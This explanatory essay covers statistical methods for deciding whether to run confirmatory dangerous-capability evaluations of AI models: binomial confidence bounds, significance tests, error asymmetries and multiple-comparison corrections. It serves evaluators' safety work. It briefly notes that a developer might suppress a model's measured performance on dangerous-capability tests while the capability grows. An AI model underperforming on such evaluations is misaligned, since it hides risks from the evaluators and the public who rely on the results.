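# Confidence bounds and significance tests in go/no-go decisions on dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

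## The decision to run a confirmatory evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests on the most advanced models, usually before release, and much of the work concerns biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Evaluators often run a cheap test first and use the result to decide whether to run a larger, slower one. To make that decision, they need a rule for how strong the evidence from the first test must be. There are several statistical rules they could use, and these can lead to different decisions on the same result.

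*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Carter Musheno, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) calls a skill dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges. The same model may also help a trained virologist with a laboratory a good deal and a novice without one very little. An evaluator therefore has to specify the harmful outcome, the kind of person attempting it and the obstacle the model might remove, and then measure what the model adds to the tools that person already has.

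### Cheap tests and expensive ones

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for evaluating misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. In an automated assessment, the model answers questions or works through tasks, and software scores the results. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory know-how. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for harmful output. In a human uplift trial, experimenters give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do.

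In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio estimates that an automated benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a human trial with enough participants costs millions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it took to build. SecureBio compares automated evaluations to in vitro studies in drug discovery, which test a compound on cells in a dish, and human trials to the clinical trials in patients that come later.

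One biology trial gives an idea of the labour involved. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 novices into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. With full attendance, that would be nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time. The sessions ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

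Evaluations require other resources besides money. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step test of whether an evaluation is proportionate to what it demands of a developer. According to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary from a co-author's company, these demands include computing power, development effort and disruption to infrastructure or deployment. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often have little time, limited access to the model and limited information about it.

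Evaluators therefore screen models before running a confirmatory evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated evaluations as particularly valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) outlines a screening procedure that uses a regression, fitted to data from past human trials, to predict from a model's benchmark scores how much the model would help people do harm. Researchers would then run a new human trial only as a spot check, or when the prediction passed a preset threshold.

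The smaller, cheaper test in such a scheme is the *screening evaluation*. The larger one, which is meant to settle whether the capability is present, is the *confirmatory evaluation*. It may involve people, or it may be a bigger automated evaluation with more runs and more work on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that bring out what a model can do. A *go* is a decision to run the confirmatory evaluation, not to release the model, and a *no-go* is a decision not to run it.

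### The parallel with drug trials

Drug companies face a similar choice after a Phase 2 trial, when they decide whether the results are promising enough to justify a Phase 3 trial, as the US Food and Drug Administration explains in *22 Case Studies* (2017). In Phase 2, a few hundred patients take the drug, and researchers often measure laboratory values instead of how patients feel or how long they live. A Phase 3 trial typically enrols 300 to 3,000 people, follows them for longer and generally does measure those outcomes.

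The statisticians Sun, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ETZ*, call the earlier trial a "feeder" study and warn against treating the confirmatory study as the same trial with more patients, because sponsors often change the dose, the main outcome or the patient group between the two. A virology quiz differs from a laboratory trial in a similar way. For deciding whether to run the confirmatory study, Sun and colleagues propose replacing the usual significance tests with confidence sets, which are ranges of values that the data do not reject. They also propose replacing the usual power calculation with a "confidently bounded quantile", a forecast of the larger trial's result that starts from a cautious reading of the smaller one.

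*Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* (2025) lists a further Phase 2 study as another option for sponsors, besides proceeding or stopping. AI evaluators can do the equivalent at little cost by adding runs. The same paper proposes judging Phase 2 trials by whether they let people decide accurately, rather than by how many drugs advance. Screening evaluations should be judged the same way, because one that sends every model or no model to a confirmatory evaluation doesn't help evaluators decide which models need one.

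The parallel with drug trials does not extend to incentives. When a drug works in Phase 2, the sponsor is pleased and wants to continue. A model's success at a dangerous task is unwelcome to its developer, because a go means more expense and perhaps a later release. A developer running its own screening evaluation therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a no-go. SecureBio can easily imagine a firm suppressing a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the capability itself keeps growing.

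### Capability rate, concern rate and uplift

In the simplest screening evaluation, a model attempts one task many times. The *capability rate* is the probability that it succeeds on a single run, given specified prompting, tools and scoring. At a rate of 20%, the model would succeed in about a fifth of a very long series of runs. Evaluators cannot observe this rate directly, only the successes in a limited number of runs.

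The capability rate depends on the set-up as well as the model. Better prompting or an extra tool can raise it, and SecureBio points out that a user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard evaluation does. No statistical method corrects for this, so even a precise estimate of the rate under weak elicitation doesn't measure the rate such a user could reach.

The *concern rate* is the capability rate above which the evaluator would want to act. The evaluator has to set it before seeing any results, based on a judgement about harm. Even 1% may be too high if a single success would be a catastrophe, but a much higher rate could be tolerable if the task is one early step in a long and difficult chain.

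*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it as performance with the model divided by performance without it. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of participants with AI models completed a cell-culture task, against 55.3% of those with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.25 before accounting for chance. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible.

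### Four statistical ideas

Suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions about a laboratory technique and gets eight right. Does it know anything, or did it guess well?

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a significance test is meant to reject. For the quiz, it is that the model guesses and so has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that, despite its name, a null hypothesis doesn't have to be that an effect is zero. It can also be that the effect is no greater than some chosen amount. A go/no-go decision needs this second kind of null hypothesis, which is that the capability rate is at or below the concern rate.

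The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true. A guesser gets eight or more out of ten with probability 5.5%, so the p-value for eight right answers is 0.055. Researchers customarily reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less and call the result statistically significant. Eight right answers narrowly miss this threshold, but nine would meet it easily, with a p-value of 0.011. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and that a p-value above 0.05 does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

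*Power* is the probability, before anyone collects data, that the test will reject the null hypothesis if a stated alternative is true. If the model can answer 80% of such questions correctly, it has only about a 38% chance of getting the nine or ten right answers that significance requires. The quiz is so short that a model with this much knowledge will usually not reach a significant score.

A *confidence interval* is a range of values computed from the data by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, commonly 95%. As Greenland and colleagues stress, that rate describes the method's record over many studies, not the chance that a particular interval is right. For a score of eight out of ten, a standard exact method gives a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. The data are therefore compatible with both guessing and near mastery, which reporting only "not significant" would leave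 out. Researchers can also compute one end alone. A *lower confidence bound* supports claims that a capability is present, and an *upper confidence bound* supports claims that it is absent or rare.

AI evaluators sometimes report no confidence bounds or significance tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

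### Two ways to be wrong

A *false go* is a decision to run the confirmatory evaluation on a model whose capability rate is below the concern rate. A *false no-go* is a decision not to run it on a model whose capability rate is above the concern rate. Clinical statisticians distinguish the same two errors. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* (2024) links an incorrect "go" to the type I error of a significance test (rejecting a true null hypothesis) and an incorrect "stop" to the type II error (failing to reject a false one).

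The usual settings of a significance test limit false positives more tightly than false negatives. Researchers commonly use a 5% cut-off and plan for 80% power, so they accept a 5% risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis and a 20% risk of missing the effect they planned for. Greenland and colleagues observe that any test with this imbalance favours the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the model falls below the concern rate, the convention favours a no-go on the confirmatory evaluation, whether or not anyone intended it.

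Drug development offers an old argument for guarding more against a false go than a false no-go. A false go exposes more patients to a useless treatment and wastes funds, while a false no-go saves money but misses a treatment that might have helped. Investigators often consider the missed treatment the less important error, according to *Multistage designs for phase II clinical trials* (1996). *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (2020) is more tolerant of a false go in Phase 2 trials. It allows a significance cut-off of 10% or even higher, because later trials will check a positive result before it changes medical practice.

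A negative result gets no comparable check, because hardly anyone tests a drug again once its sponsor drops it. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the "False-Negatives" in Clinical Development*, argue that sponsors therefore underrate the loss from dropping a good drug. If a Phase 3 study costs $163 million and a successful drug returns $2.5 billion, as they assume, abandoning one good drug costs a sponsor as much as about fifteen wasted Phase 3 studies. Strict screening looks better when good drugs are rare. When Burt and colleagues assumed that only a tenth of candidates worked and that each trial participant was expensive, the usual low-powered Phase 2 trial did better than a larger one. So a false go is not always the drug sponsor's worse mistake, although many trials are run as if it were.

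An AI evaluator has more reason to fear a false no-go than a drug sponsor does. A false go wastes the money, months and scarce experts' time spent on the confirmatory evaluation. A false no-go leaves a dangerous capability unexamined, and the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs. SecureBio considers wrongly ruling out a biological risk far worse than a false alarm, and contrasts this with drug approval, where the loss from missing a good drug is limited. For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift researchers to put avoiding false negatives ahead of avoiding false positives, reversing the usual priorities of behavioural science. Most of the people harmed by a false no-go would also have had no part in the decision, whereas a sponsor that drops a good drug bears much of the loss itself, and patients bear the rest.

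Even so, go is not always the right decision. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat a full laboratory trial once a year, and not for every model. At that pace, a false go on one model can use up the trial that another model needed, resulting in a false no-go for the second model. A false no-go may also do little harm if the developer applies strong safeguards regardless of the result, but the harm could be very great if the developer treats the no-go as proof of safety.

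### Six successes in forty runs

The choice of rule matters most when a result is neither plainly alarming nor plainly reassuring. For example, suppose an evaluator sets a concern rate of 10% and has a model attempt a dangerous task 40 times with the same prompting, tools and scoring. The runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in any other. The model succeeds six times.

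Six successes in 40 runs is 15%, which is above the concern rate. But a model with a capability rate of exactly 10% would average four successes, and six is not far from four. The confirmatory evaluation would cost many times as much as the 40 runs, and the evaluator has to choose between go and no-go.

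## Confidence bounds and significance tests for one capability rate

An evaluator can analyse six successes in 40 runs with a significance test, which gives a yes or no about one chosen rate, or with a confidence bound, which gives a number. For one capability rate and one threshold, the two lead to the same decision because statisticians build confidence bounds from significance tests.

Both methods treat each run as a random draw with a fixed chance of success. This suits AI models because they produce their output by sampling from a probability distribution (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*). The number of successes in 40 runs then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a weighted coin. Thulin (2013) remarks in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the binomial, unusually for a statistical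 model, is often an accurate description of the data and not just an approximation. But the binomial doesn't suit every evaluation. Evaluators can often set a language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its sampling, to zero. The model then gives the same output every time, so 40 runs provide no more information than one.

### Testing every candidate rate

The general method comes from Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). Before collecting data, an evaluator takes a candidate capability rate, say 5%, and works out which scores out of 40 would be surprisingly high for a model with that rate. Such a model would score five or more with probability 4.8%, so a test at the 5% level rejects the 5% rate on a score of five or more. Neyman calls the results that do not lead to rejection, here scores of four or less, the "region of acceptance" for that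 rate.

Every other rate between 0% and 100% gets a region of acceptance in the same way. Once the evaluation has been run, the confidence set consists of every rate whose region of acceptance contains the actual score. The results for five of the candidate rates are as follows.

| Candidate rate | Scores out of 40 that the test does not reject | Chance of such a score at that rate | Kept after a score of 6? |
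|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 to 4 | 95.2% | No |
| 6% | 0 to 5 | 96.9% | No |
| 7% | 0 to 6 | 98.0% | Yes |
| 10% | 0 to 7 | 95.8% | Yes |
| 15% | 0 to 10 | 97.0% | Yes |

A score of six rules out capability rates of 5% and 6% but not 7% or higher. The lower confidence bound is the dividing line, at about 6.7%.

The set contains the true rate in at least 95% of evaluations, because it leaves out that rate only when the test of it rejects, and each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting its own rate when that rate is true. Suppose the true rate is 7%, which the evaluator doesn't know. The test of 7% rejects only on a score of seven or more, and a model with that rate gets such a score 2% of the time, so the set includes 7% in 98% of evaluations. In symbols, if A(p) is the region of acceptance of the rate p, and S(x) is the set of rates kept after a score of x, then p is in S(x) exactly when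 x is in A(p). The probability that the set contains the true rate is therefore the probability that the score falls in the true rate's region of acceptance, which is at least 95%.

Although the method runs infinitely many tests, only the test of the true rate can produce a false positive, because rejecting any other rate is correct. The set therefore misses the true rate only when that one test rejects it, so false positives don't accumulate as they usually do when running many tests.

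The tests in the table reject a rate when the score is too high for it, so they rule out only low rates and give a lower bound. Tests that reject a rate when the score is too low for it rule out high rates and give an upper bound. Neyman points out that people often need only one bound. A seed merchant wants to know the lowest percentage of seeds that can be guaranteed to germinate, and a buyer of manufactured goods wants an upper limit on the percentage that are defective. Similarly, an evaluator needs a lower bound to claim that a capability is present and an upper bound to claim that it is absent.

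### The bounds for six successes in forty

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, had already worked out confidence limits for a binomial rate, with charts for reading them off. For x successes in n runs, at confidence 1 − α, the lower bound L and the upper bound U are the solutions of two equations:

Σ C(n, k) Lᵏ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summing over k from x to n

Σ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summing over k from 0 to x

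Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n runs succeed. L is the rate at which a score of x or higher would have probability α, and U is the rate at which a score of x or lower would. Standard statistical software computes both as quantiles of beta distributions. L is the α quantile of the distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and U is the 1 − α quantile of the one with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

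For six successes in 40 runs and α = 5%, L is 6.7% and U is 27.5%. The evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the capability rate is at least 6.7%, or that it is at most 27.5%. The concern rate of 10% lies between these bounds.

The significance test leads to the same conclusion. Its null hypothesis is that the capability rate is at most 10%. A model with a rate of exactly 10% would score six or more with probability 0.21, and a model with a lower rate would be less likely to do so. The p-value is therefore 0.21, far above 0.05, and the test does not reject the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is instead that the rate is at least 10%, the p-value is the probability of six or fewer successes at a rate of 10%, which is 0.90, so this test does not reject either. The evaluator has shown neither that the capability rate is above the concern rate nor that it is below.

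With 40 runs, the result usually doesn't show whether the rate is above or below 10%. Showing that it is above 10% takes at least eight successes, and showing that it is below 10% requires all 40 runs to fail, so any score from one to seven is inconclusive. Given six successes, an evaluator who requires proof that the capability is present before running a confirmatory evaluation would not run one (a no-go), while an evaluator who requires proof that it is absent before skipping one would run it (a go). The decision therefore depends heavily on which claim needs proof, but is the same whether the evaluator uses a significance test or a confidence bound.

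Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval by default, which for this result runs from 5.7% to 29.8%. Each end of that interval is a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. An evaluator who compares the lower end with the concern rate is therefore in effect testing at the 2.5% level, and will need nine successes instead of eight for a significant result.

### Why the test and the bound agree

This agreement between the test and the bound holds beyond this example. The probability of scoring x or more rises with the capability rate, and the lower bound is the rate at which that probability reaches 5%. The p-value is the same probability at a rate of 10%. If the bound is above 10%, the p-value is therefore below 0.05 and the test rejects. If the bound is below 10%, the p-value is above 0.05 and the test does not reject. The bound would equal 10% only if the p-value were exactly 0.05, and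 no score out of 40 gives that p-value.

In the example, the test and the lower bound have the same cut-off of eight successes. With seven, the p-value is 0.10 and the lower bound is 8.5%, so neither method shows that the rate exceeds 10%. With eight, the p-value is 0.042 and the lower bound is 10.4%, so both do. In the same way, the upper bound agrees with the test of whether the rate is below the threshold.

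This limits what an evaluator can gain from the proposal by Sun and colleagues to replace significance tests with confidence sets. They address multiple hypothesis testing, in which a study judges several outcomes or doses at once. An evaluator with one capability rate, one concern rate and a fixed confidence level would make the same go/no-go decisions with either method. Any advantage in this simple case would come from what the evaluator learns and reports besides the decision.

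### What a bound adds to the decision

The bounds give the evaluator an answer for every possible concern rate, while the test of 10% gives one only for 10%. After six successes in 40 runs, the evaluator can say that the capability rate is above 5% and below 30%, but not whether it is above or below 10% or 20%.

This is useful when people disagree about the concern rate or later revise it. Suppose a biosecurity adviser persuades the evaluator that one success in twenty would already be alarming. The p-value of 0.21 applies only to the old threshold, so the evaluator would have to run another test. The lower bound of 6.7% already exceeds 5%, so it supports a go without one. The evaluator also doesn't need to correct for looking at several thresholds. If the true rate is at or above the lower bound, it exceeds every smaller threshold, so a claim that it exceeds one of them can be wrong only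 if the bound is wrong.

The evaluator still needs to fix the concern rate before the results are in, because confidence bounds do not stop people from choosing the decision they want. If the rate were left open, the bound would still be valid, but a developer who wanted a no-go could choose a concern rate just above it.

An upper bound also makes it harder to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of absence. Suppose the concern rate is 10%, and a model succeeds once in five runs in one evaluation and 42 times in 400 in another. Both results give a p-value of about 0.4, so a reader who sees only the p-values can't tell them apart, and a report could describe both as "no significant evidence of dangerous capability". But the upper bound is about 66% for the first evaluation, which provides almost no information about the rate, and 13% for the second, which shows that the rate cannot be far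 above the concern rate.

An evaluator could also avoid these problems by reporting p-values for many thresholds, in both directions. But the thresholds that the tests fail to reject make up the confidence set, so the evaluator would be reporting the bounds in a less convenient form. Arawjo (2026) takes a similar view in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which presents a software package for analysing small AI evaluations. The package puts confidence intervals first and keeps p-values mainly because journals and researchers may expect them.

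Significance tests work particularly badly when the null hypothesis is zero capability. A model whose capability rate is zero never succeeds, so a single success refutes the hypothesis, whether it comes in five runs or five thousand. The p-value is then zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence of danger even though one success in 40 runs shows only that the rate is at least 0.13%, the lower confidence bound. This reasoning also assumes that the success is real. If the scoring software sometimes passes a failed attempt, a model with no capability will occasionally appear to succeed, so an apparent success no longer refutes the hypothesis.

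### What the 95% refers to

The most common objection to confidence bounds is that they don't give the probability people want. The 95% describes how often the method's bounds are correct over repeated use, so a lower bound of 6.7% does not mean there is a 95% chance that the capability rate is above 6.7%. In Neyman's theory, the true rate is a fixed number, and the bound is fixed too once the score is known. The bound is then either below the true rate or above it, and the theory does not assign a probability to either case.

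An example in the same paper shows how much this can matter. A statistician wants to estimate an unknown maximum from two measurements, which are random numbers between zero and that maximum. Neyman gives two methods of computing an interval, each of which captures the maximum in exactly 75% of cases. When the measurements are 0.1 and 1.9, one method gives an interval from 1.33 to 4 and the other an interval from 1.9 to 3.8. The maximum must be at least 1.9, since one measurement was that large, so the data rule out the part of the first interval below 1.9. The second interval is therefore more trustworthy in this case, even though the two methods are equally reliable over many uses.

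Bayesian statisticians can calculate the probability that the capability rate is above a threshold, but they need an extra assumption. This is the prior, a distribution describing how plausible each capability rate was before the evaluation, which they update with the data. A common default is the Jeffreys prior, which is meant to carry little information. With that prior, six successes in 40 runs leave an 85% probability that the capability rate is above 10%. This is compatible with the non-significant p-value of 0.21, because the p-value is not the probability that the rate is 10% or less.

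The 85% depends on the prior. Suppose the evaluator had expected a rate of around 5%, with only a 14% chance that it was above 10%. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, for example, fits these expectations and gives a probability of 62% after the same six successes. A developer that wants to avoid a confirmatory evaluation has a reason to argue for a sceptical prior, and an outside evaluator may have no good way to prove that prior wrong. A confidence bound avoids this dispute because its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is.

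The guarantee is also better suited to a rule than to a single case. Neyman notes that it doesn't require repeating the same problem: a statistician who faces a thousand different problems, each with its own unknown value, will still be right in about the stated share of them. Similarly, if an institute screens many models on many tasks and always uses 95% lower bounds, at most about one in twenty of those bounds will be too high. This is less reassuring for a single decision about one unusually capable model, and an evaluator who has good prior information would be unwise to ignore that information.

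### Exact and approximate bounds

Statisticians also object that the Clopper–Pearson method is too cautious. They call it "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not an approximation, but its coverage, meaning how often it captures the true rate, is usually higher than the stated 95%. This is because scores are whole numbers, so a test can seldom have exactly a 5% chance of rejecting a true rate. In the table of candidate rates, if the true rate were 7%, a score of six or more would occur 5.8% of the time and a score of seven or more 2% of the time. Since 5.8% exceeds the 5% limit, the test can reject 7% only at seven or more.

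Agresti and Coull (1998) state the objection in the title of their paper, *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must never fall below the stated level. For 40 observations or fewer, they recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. The Wilson interval is also found by testing every candidate rate, but it replaces the binomial probabilities with a normal curve whose spread is calculated from the candidate rate. The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of the Bayesian posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior. Brown, Cai and DasGupta advise against the textbook formula, the Wald interval, which also uses a normal curve but calculates its spread from the observed rate. With 100 observations,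 the Wald interval's coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

Arawjo compared these methods by simulating small AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items and true success rates from 2% to 98%. In the table below, the first two columns of figures give the one-sided 95% bounds for six successes in 40 runs. The remaining columns come from the simulations, which used two-sided 95% intervals.

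| Method | Lower bound, 6 of 40 | Upper bound, 6 of 40 | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.7% | 27.5% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |
| Wilson | 8.0% | 26.5% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 7.6% | 26.0% | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Wald | 5.7% | 24.3% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |

The Wald interval is unsuitable. A model with a rare capability will often have no successes in a short evaluation, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width at 0%, as if it were proven that the model could never succeed. The other three methods give much closer results. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which is about a tenth narrower than the exact interval and has average coverage close to 95%.

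A go/no-go decision concerns one model with one capability rate, and a method with good average coverage may still have poor coverage at that rate. Brown and colleagues also warn that the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution affects one-sided bounds more than two-sided intervals, because errors at one end no longer offset errors at the other. Direct calculation shows that with 40 runs and a true rate of 7.9%, the Wilson lower bound will be too high in about 9% of evaluations, rather than the intended 5%. If the true rate is 9.5%, the Jeffreys upper bound will be too low in nearly 10%.

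None of this affects the decision for six successes in 40 runs. All three of the better methods put the lower bound below 10% and the upper bound well above it, and under all three it takes eight successes to show that the rate exceeds 10%. The choice of method does matter for one success in 40, where the upper bound is 11.3% by Clopper–Pearson, 10.5% by Wilson and 9.4% by Jeffreys. Of the three, only the Jeffreys bound would lead an evaluator to conclude that the capability rate is below the concern rate.

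The word "conservative" can also mislead. An exact lower bound makes evaluators slower to conclude that a capability is present, which protects against a false no-go but makes a false go more likely. If a missed danger is the worse mistake, evaluators need an exact upper bound, which makes them slower to conclude that the capability is absent. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level. These intervals need larger samples. By his calculation, an exact 95% interval five percentage points wide takes 329 observations when the rate is about 5%, whereas the simplest normal approximation would suggest 292. The difference could be expensive in a human trial, but in an automated screening evaluation it is only a few dozen more runs, so an evaluator who means to rule out a capability has little reason to settle for an approximate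 upper bound.

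## Decisions that rest on several outcomes

Most evaluations measure more than one capability. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes assessments that test whether a model has any of several capabilities named in advance, and developers base their next decisions on the result. One result out of many can therefore lead to a go decision. In these cases, significance tests and confidence sets can lead an evaluator to different conclusions.

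### Ten capabilities and one correction

Suppose an evaluator tests ten capabilities, with 40 runs and a concern rate of 10% for each, and plans a no-go if any rate looks too high. For a single capability, eight successes are enough to show at the 5% level that the rate exceeds 10%. If all ten true rates were exactly 10%, each capability would have a 4.2% chance of producing eight or more successes, and the chance of this happening for at least one capability would be 35%. That 35% is the *familywise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests.

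In its guidance *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), the European drug regulator EMEA gives the example of five independent tests at the 2.5% level, which together have a 12% chance of producing at least one false positive. According to the guidance, the problem arises whenever someone can choose the most favourable of several results. The same problem arises when any one of ten capabilities can trigger a go decision.

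The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests is allowed 0.5% instead of 5%. This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% even if the results are related, because the chance that at least one of ten events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. In the example, the correction raises the number of successes needed from 8 to 11. A score of 10 is not quite enough, because a model with a 10% success rate scores 10 or more with probability 0.506%, slightly above the 0.5% limit.

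The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for joint confidence intervals in evaluations with fewer than 100 items, assumes that the results are independent. For ten tests with an overall error rate of 5%, it sets the significance level of each test at 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.512%, so ten successes are enough for a significant result.

| Rule | Successes needed | Chance of a false flag if all ten rates are 10% | Chance of flagging a capability with a 20% rate |
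|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 35% | 56% |
| Šidák | 10 | 4.9% | 27% |
| Bonferroni | 11 | 1.5% | 16% |

With the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator would miss a capability whose rate is twice the concern rate about five times in six. The evaluator would need 86 runs per capability instead of 40 to restore the 56% chance of flagging it.

Independence is a reasonable assumption here because the evaluator uses separate runs for each capability. It would not hold if the evaluator scored the same runs on several metrics or compared several models on the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. The six uncorrected pairwise comparisons produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, whereas six independent tests would produce at least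 one 26.5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate in the simulation from 19% to 4%.

### Rejections for the wrong reason

An evaluator could instead use an *omnibus test*, a single test of a null hypothesis about all the rates together. In the simulation of four models, such a test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as intended. But rejecting the null hypothesis does not show which capability's rate differs from it, or in which direction.

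For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that all ten success rates equal 10%, and the model fails all 400 runs. A chi-squared test, which sums the scaled squared gaps between observed and expected counts, gives a p-value of about three in a million. The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis, but an evaluator who took a significant result as a sign of danger would send this model to a confirmatory evaluation because it had failed every task.

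Jason Hsu, a co-author of the drug-trial proposal by Sun and colleagues, objected in 1989 that the power of an omnibus test includes rejections for the wrong reason. Suppose a psychiatric drug works at the medium dose but not at the high or low dose. The omnibus test may reject because, by chance, the high dose looked effective and the medium dose did not. A standard power calculation counts that as a success, although the sponsor would take the wrong dose into the next trial.

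Evaluators can make the same mistake with ten separate tests if they count only how often the result is a go. Suppose one capability has a rate of 20% and the other nine have rates of exactly 10%. Without a correction, the evaluator reaches a go 70% of the time. But in 14% of evaluations, the evaluator misses the capability at 20% and flags only others that do not exceed the concern rate. If the confirmatory evaluation then covers only the flagged capabilities, it will omit the one at 20% and may give false reassurance about the model. If it covers all ten, having flagged the wrong capabilities does little harm.

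Hsu proposed planning studies around the probability of a "correct and useful" inference instead. Ohio State University's *Sample size computation for multiple comparisons* defines an inference as correct if every difference it reports is in the right direction, and useful if it detects every difference large enough to matter. In the example, a result is correct and useful if it flags only the capability at 20%. Without a correction, this happens in 38% of evaluations.

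Sun and colleagues point out that a study with a 5% chance of an incorrect inference has at most a 95% chance of a correct and useful one. A sponsor who claims 97% power for such a study must therefore be counting some false successes.

A rejection can also mislead when the hypotheses leave out some possibilities. *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference* (Davidov, 2026) discusses tests that compare "no effect on any outcome" with "improvement in at least one outcome and harm in none". If one outcome improves and the others get worse, neither hypothesis is true. The test may still reject the first, and a researcher may then conclude that the treatment improves every outcome. Davidov proposes accepting the rejection only after a second test checks whether the data fit either hypothesis.

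### One confidence set for every claim

Sun and colleagues avoid these errors by drawing every conclusion from one confidence set. They prove that if the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the truth, there is at least a 95% chance that all the claims that hold at every point in the set are correct, however many there are.

Let θ be the list of all the true rates and C the confidence set, with P(θ ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α. Suppose the evaluator makes only claims that hold at every point in C. If C contains θ, all those claims hold at θ and are therefore correct. A claim can be wrong only if C does not contain θ, so the probability that at least one claim is wrong is at most α.

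The proof does not depend on the number of claims, so the evaluator can add claims even after seeing the results. But each claim must hold throughout the set, not just in part of it.

The theorem requires a set that covers all the rates jointly. Ten separate 95% bounds do not provide one, because if the results are independent, the chance that all ten bounds hold may be as low as 60%. Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026) note in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* that intervals that adjust for multiple comparisons are typically much wider than separate ones.

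The simplest joint confidence set for the ten capabilities uses a 99.5% lower bound for each. After eight successes in 40 runs, the 95% lower bound is 10.4%, but the 99.5% lower bound is 6.8%. The 99.5% bound exceeds 10% only with 11 or more successes, the same number the Bonferroni test requires. The evaluator therefore flags the same capabilities with either method, and has a 16% chance of flagging one whose true success rate is 20%.

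Replacing tests with confidence sets therefore does not remove the need to correct for looking at ten capabilities, but the evaluator learns which rates are high and how high they might be. For the model that failed all 400 runs, 99.5% upper bounds put every rate below 12.4%. An evaluator might mistake the omnibus p-value for evidence of danger, but would be unlikely to misread these bounds that way.

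### Dividing up the possibilities

Statisticians can build a less cautious joint set with the *partitioning principle*, which *Principles in harmony* (2026) traces to work by Stefansson and colleagues in 1988. Statisticians who use it divide all possible combinations of true values into non-overlapping regions and test each region at the 5% level. As in Neyman's method, only the test of the region that contains the truth can produce a false rejection, and the test can differ from region to region.

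Sun and colleagues apply this to a drug trial with two outcomes, such as memory and the ability to carry out daily activities. The drug may help with neither, only the first, only the second, or both. The sponsor can proceed if the data rule out "neither" and at least one of the two "only" cases. Ruling out "neither" requires a correction because the sponsor could wrongly credit the drug with either benefit, but ruling out an "only" case doesn't, because the drug lacks just one benefit the sponsor could wrongly claim.

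The same partition works for two dangerous capabilities, such as virology and hacking, with 40 runs each and a concern rate of 10%.

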